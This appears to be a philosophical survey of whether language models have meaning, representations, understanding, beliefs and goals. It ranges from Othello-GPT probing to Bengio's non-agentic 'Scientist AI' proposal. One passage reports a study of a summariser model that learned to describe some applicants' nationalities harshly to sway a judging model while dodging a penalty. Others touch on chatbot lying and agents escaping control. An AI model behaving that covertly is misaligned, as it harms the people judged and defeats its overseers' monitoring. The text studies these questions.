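Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, even though nobody can point to what they stand for. Understanding "perpetual motion machine" means knowing, for instance, that it would run forever without fuel and that physics rules it out. People use these relations whenever they write, so a model could learn them from text.

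Millière and Buckner report several objections. If a word's meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, then revising one part may change the meaning of every word. Relations among words also don't obviously determine what would make a sentence true. And a model may have learned which words go together without learning what follows from what. Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory, also required the network to connect with both perception and behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.

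Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential knowledge, such as knowing that anyone who buys a car has bought a vehicle, from referential knowledge, such as knowing which things in the world are cars. A theory of meaning has to cover both. He thinks it would be odd to deny that models have the inferential kind, and he offers evidence for a weak form of the referential kind. The vectors for words in English and in another language form such similar patterns that a program can match them and extract a bilingual dictionary without example translations. Researchers have also matched word vectors with vectors from image models. If the pattern of words is similar enough to the pattern of things, it could help determine which word stands for which thing. Søgaard calls this weak because it connects one representation with another and not with the world. Matching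 patterns may also leave several candidates for what a word stands for, since different sets of things can stand in the same relations.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen base their reply on Saul Kripke's account of names. Someone who has heard of Balzac but wrongly believes he was a painter still refers to Balzac when she asks what he painted, because her use of the name belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to the people who named him. If language models count as members of our linguistic community, their uses of "Balzac" may belong to the same chain.

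Intentions still matter on this account, because Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, since developers build models to continue past usage. Jessica Pepp argues that the intention is unnecessary, because people can also pass on a name by mechanical repetition. Neither argument covers new names that a model introduces, such as a name for part of a picture it has just made out of typed characters, because a new name has no history. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that we may credit the model with the necessary intention if that best explains its behaviour. On their view, at least some meaningful speech requires something like an aim.

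Even if these accounts succeed, they show that a model's words have meaning, not that the model understands them. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who sounds out French sentences without knowing French. Whether his sentences mean anything is a separate question from what he believes or wants. To find out whether a model represents what its words are about, we have to examine its internal states.

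### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from the main philosophical theories of representation. Their recurring example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Using a probe, the researchers could read from the model's vectors whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the vectors to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

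| Condition | What a state must do to represent something | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Carry information about it | Probes can read the Othello board |
| Causal power | Affect what the system does | Editing the board changes the predicted moves |
| Reasoning | Take part in processes that resemble ordinary reasoning | Othello-GPT did equally well on games with an opening move left out of its training |
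| Structure | Stand in relations to other states that mirror relations in the world | After examples of red shades and their numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could predict the codes for blues |
| Selection | Owe its role to a process like evolution | Training keeps the weights that reduce errors |

The evidence for reasoning is the weakest. Othello-GPT may depend on thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, and language models that have learned that A is B sometimes fail to answer when asked what B is. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a system can meet these conditions to varying degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. Othello-GPT is also a small network trained on one game, so its internal representation of the board is evidence of what transformers can learn, but not of how well a chat model represents the world.

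The selection condition comes closest to requiring a goal. It is meant to explain how a representation can be mistaken. Suppose a cell in a frog's brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees. We could call its response to a bee an error, or we could say that the cell correctly represents "fly or bee". If evolution kept the cell because it helped frogs catch flies, then its function is to detect flies, and its response to a bee is an error. But a state can have a function without having a goal, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood. So even if understanding requires states with functions, it doesn't follow that the system must have goals of its own.

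Philosophers disagree about which kind of training gives a language model the functions it needs for its words to refer to the world. Predicting the next word may select only for keeping track of words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training on people's ratings can select for keeping track of the world, because raters prefer factually correct answers. Søgaard objects that a model might already be so good that this training changes none of its weights. The copies from before and after would then be identical, but on this view only the later one would have words that refer to the world. Defenders of the view could accept this, since a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. But then no experiment on a model's vectors could show whether its words refer to anything.

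### Levels of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three levels of understanding by what a model connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. Its strongest responses were to that bridge alone, not to bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

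*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as "Michael Jordan is a basketball player", and tracks changes. The lookups that models use for boxes and keys would be a limited example.

*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that unifies them. Neel Nanda and colleagues found a clear case in a small transformer trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. At first the network memorised its training examples, so it got them all right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned to place numbers on a circle and add them by moving around it. This let it solve sums it had never seen, and it then discarded what it had memorised.

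A system could reach all three levels of understanding that Beckmann and Queloz describe without having any goals, but this is partly because of how they define understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding a warning includes being disposed to avoid the danger will say that their definition covers only part of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz argue only that models have the internal organisation to support something like understanding, that shallow rules operate alongside it, and that this mixture differs from human thought.

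### Why a belief needs a desire

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they do not conclude that the models have beliefs. Ana's belief that it will rain explains why she takes an umbrella only if we also assume that she wants to stay dry. If she enjoyed getting wet, the same belief would lead her to leave the umbrella at home. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker therefore defined belief and desire together. To desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

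Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Others require internal states that represent the world and play the right part in producing behaviour. On either view, a representation counts as a belief only if it guides action in a reasonably stable way.

There is some evidence that models pursue goals. In bargaining games, ChatGPT models changed their offers after playing the other role. Coding agents divide a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. Everitt and colleagues' scores measure goal pursuit directly. But users set the agents' goals, and an agent typically starts each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because a slight change in wording can make a model behave so differently that it is hard to see its outputs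 as different ways of pursuing the same goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the objection that language models behave too inconsistently to have desires. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a good poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour. Both replies risk fitting almost any behaviour. If every change of behaviour can count as a new agent, instability could never be evidence against desires, and almost any polite answer is compatible with wanting to please. The first reply would gain support if a model kept the same aim throughout a conversation, even when requests were reworded or obstacles were added. Testing the second would require cases in which what pleases the user differs from what the model would otherwise say. Goldstein and Levinstein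 also call for tests of how game strategies change with the prompt, and leave the question open.

Researchers have also looked for beliefs inside models by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements. The probes had probably learned some feature that the true statements in their training data happened to share.

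### What a model does when it answers

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that ordinary conversation already settles the matter. Millière and Buckner summarise their case, which comes to this:

1. We can reliably recognise when someone answers a question.
2. By the same standards, language models answer questions.
3. Answering is a coherent act only if it comes from beliefs and intentions.
4. So language models have beliefs and intentions.

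The argument may depend too heavily on the word "answer". A pocket calculator gives the product of 17 and 23 when asked, but few people would say that it intends to help. If the calculator is answering, premise 3 is false. If it isn't, premise 2 needs more support than our habit of saying that models answer. Cappelen and Dever's best response is that a calculator can't respond to a follow-up question, explain itself or suggest something else, whereas a model does all three, and that we interpret people on the basis of nothing more than this.

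Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tests this idea using Daniel Dennett's account of belief. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour much better by assuming that it acts rationally on them. When we play against a chess computer, for instance, we ask whether it wants to capture our bishop. Frankish asked ChatGPT where Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, and it said no. If we knew only that developers built the system to converse, we could predict a suitable reply, but to predict "no" we have to treat it as believing that the wedding was in Berdychiv.

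Dennett also warns against attributing more than the predictions need. A thermostat can't distinguish rooms from other things, so we shouldn't say it believes the room is too cold, even if we say it believes something is too cold. Assuming that a model wants to give a fitting reply predicts its answers about Balzac just as well as assuming that it wants to help someone learn about him, so by the same rule we should attribute only the first desire. Frankish chose Dennett's theory because it makes it relatively easy to credit machines with mental states, but he concludes that language models have only a limited range of them and perform only one type of intentional action. A model could therefore have beliefs and desires without most of the aims that people have when they say the same words.

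Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reject even this much if it implies that models are autonomous agents. They draw on theories that take living things as the standard. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what the bacterium must do to stay alive, and nobody has to set that standard from outside. They argue that a language model doesn't meet three conditions for this kind of agency:

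- It isn't the product of its own activity, and its activity doesn't even directly affect it.
- It doesn't generate its own norms or goals.
- It isn't the lasting source of its interaction with its surroundings (a condition it fails only in part).

They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks that have a purpose without having one itself.

Patrick Butlin sets a lower bar for agency. He counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps, wherever the goal came from. Many language model agents meet this standard, as does a soldier who works out how to hold a bridge he was ordered to hold. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the soldier, unlike a language model, has a life of his own to lose. But their argument concerns autonomy, and it counts against understanding only if a system must have something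 that matters to it in order to understand language. A translator can understand a contract in which she has no stake, but she has other goals, so her case doesn't show whether a system with no goals could understand it.

### When speaking is acting

In the grid experiments, the researchers could check what the agent represented separately from what it did. In conversation, they usually have only the reply, which is both evidence of how the model interpreted the question and an action that affects the person who asked.

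Suppose a chatbot says that the bank closes at five, when it closes at six. The chatbot may believe what it says and want to inform the user, or it may believe that the bank closes at six and want the user to hurry. We can infer the belief or the desire from the reply only by assuming the other. The chatbot may also have no desire and simply produce a likely sentence. Goldstein and Levinstein face the same difficulty when they suggest that unstable answers could be lies instead of signs that a model lacks beliefs.

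Whether a model's text has any effect also depends on what surrounds the model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates competence at a task from agency, and points out that the same model can power a chat assistant or an agent, depending on the program around it. In an ordinary chat, the user can take the place of that program by carrying out what the model writes. If a model writes "turn left at the church" and a driver does so, the reply affects the car's movement as an action would, but this doesn't show that the model chose the reply for that effect.

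Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss how hard it is to establish whether a model is pursuing a goal. In their example, a model summarises loan applications for a second model to judge. The first model's training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but penalised summaries that mentioned nationality openly. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The summaries would look the same whether the model was planning to influence the second model or had acquired a habit of writing about some people more harshly.

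Researchers can separate the two by changing the listener's situation. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned only that whining works. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly no longer believes it, it probably isn't trying to change the owner's mind. Researchers could tell the chatbot that the user is already at the bank, or that nobody will read the reply. If it still says five o'clock, wanting the user to hurry is a poor explanation for its answer. Smith and colleagues warn, however, that there may be no fact that settles which beliefs and goals to attribute to current models.

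### A system that explains without acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues see it as a safer alternative to very capable agents, which they fear could escape human control. One part of the system would generate theories that explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions by giving probabilities. The system could help scientists, or estimate how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm so that a safeguard could block it. It would also have to understand agents and their deceptions, but the paper argues that a system can predict what an agent will do without being an agent itself.

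They don't assume that a system trained to predict will stay free of goals. They therefore plan to train it towards an objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the world, so that it isn't rewarded for what its answers bring about. Forecasts are especially risky because publishing one can change the outcome, as with an election. The system could avoid this by forecasting what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. Their paper is a research plan, and these measures have yet to be shown to work in a very capable system.

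An obvious objection is that scientists don't only explain observations. They choose what to observe next, and choosing an experiment for what it will reveal looks like selecting an action for its outcome. Bengio and colleagues answer that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs without training an agent to carry out research. A standard way to do this is to calculate how much each experiment should reduce uncertainty about the theories:

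expected information = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

Suppose two theories are equally probable, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Experiment A has a 90% chance of a positive result if the first theory is true and a 10% chance if the second is. For experiment B, the chances are 60% and 40%. Experiment A is expected to provide about 0.53 bits of information and experiment B only 0.03, so A is much better for telling the theories apart. A system that makes this comparison has only answered a question about two experiments, and a person can decide whether to run either of them.

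This answers the objection as long as someone makes that decision. If a laboratory's software automatically ran the top-ranked experiment and returned the result, the laboratory as a whole would be selecting actions for the information they bring, even though the part that calculates the ranking hadn't changed. Inquiry also requires choices before any experiment, because no computer can examine every theory and something has to determine which ones to develop. A system that became good at this would be selecting its own computations for their results. That is a very limited kind of goal pursuit and needn't extend to the outside world, but "non-agentic" would then describe what the system's choices can affect more than an absence of choices.

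Cappelen and Dever's argument would also apply to this system, because it answers questions and so, by premise 3, would have intentions. Anyone who thinks a Scientist AI could exist as described has to reject premise 3 or accept that some intentions are harmless. An experimenter could test for the harmful kind by asking about the past, which no answer can change. If the system's answer about where Balzac was married changed depending on what the reader planned to do with it, the system would be choosing its answers for their effects.
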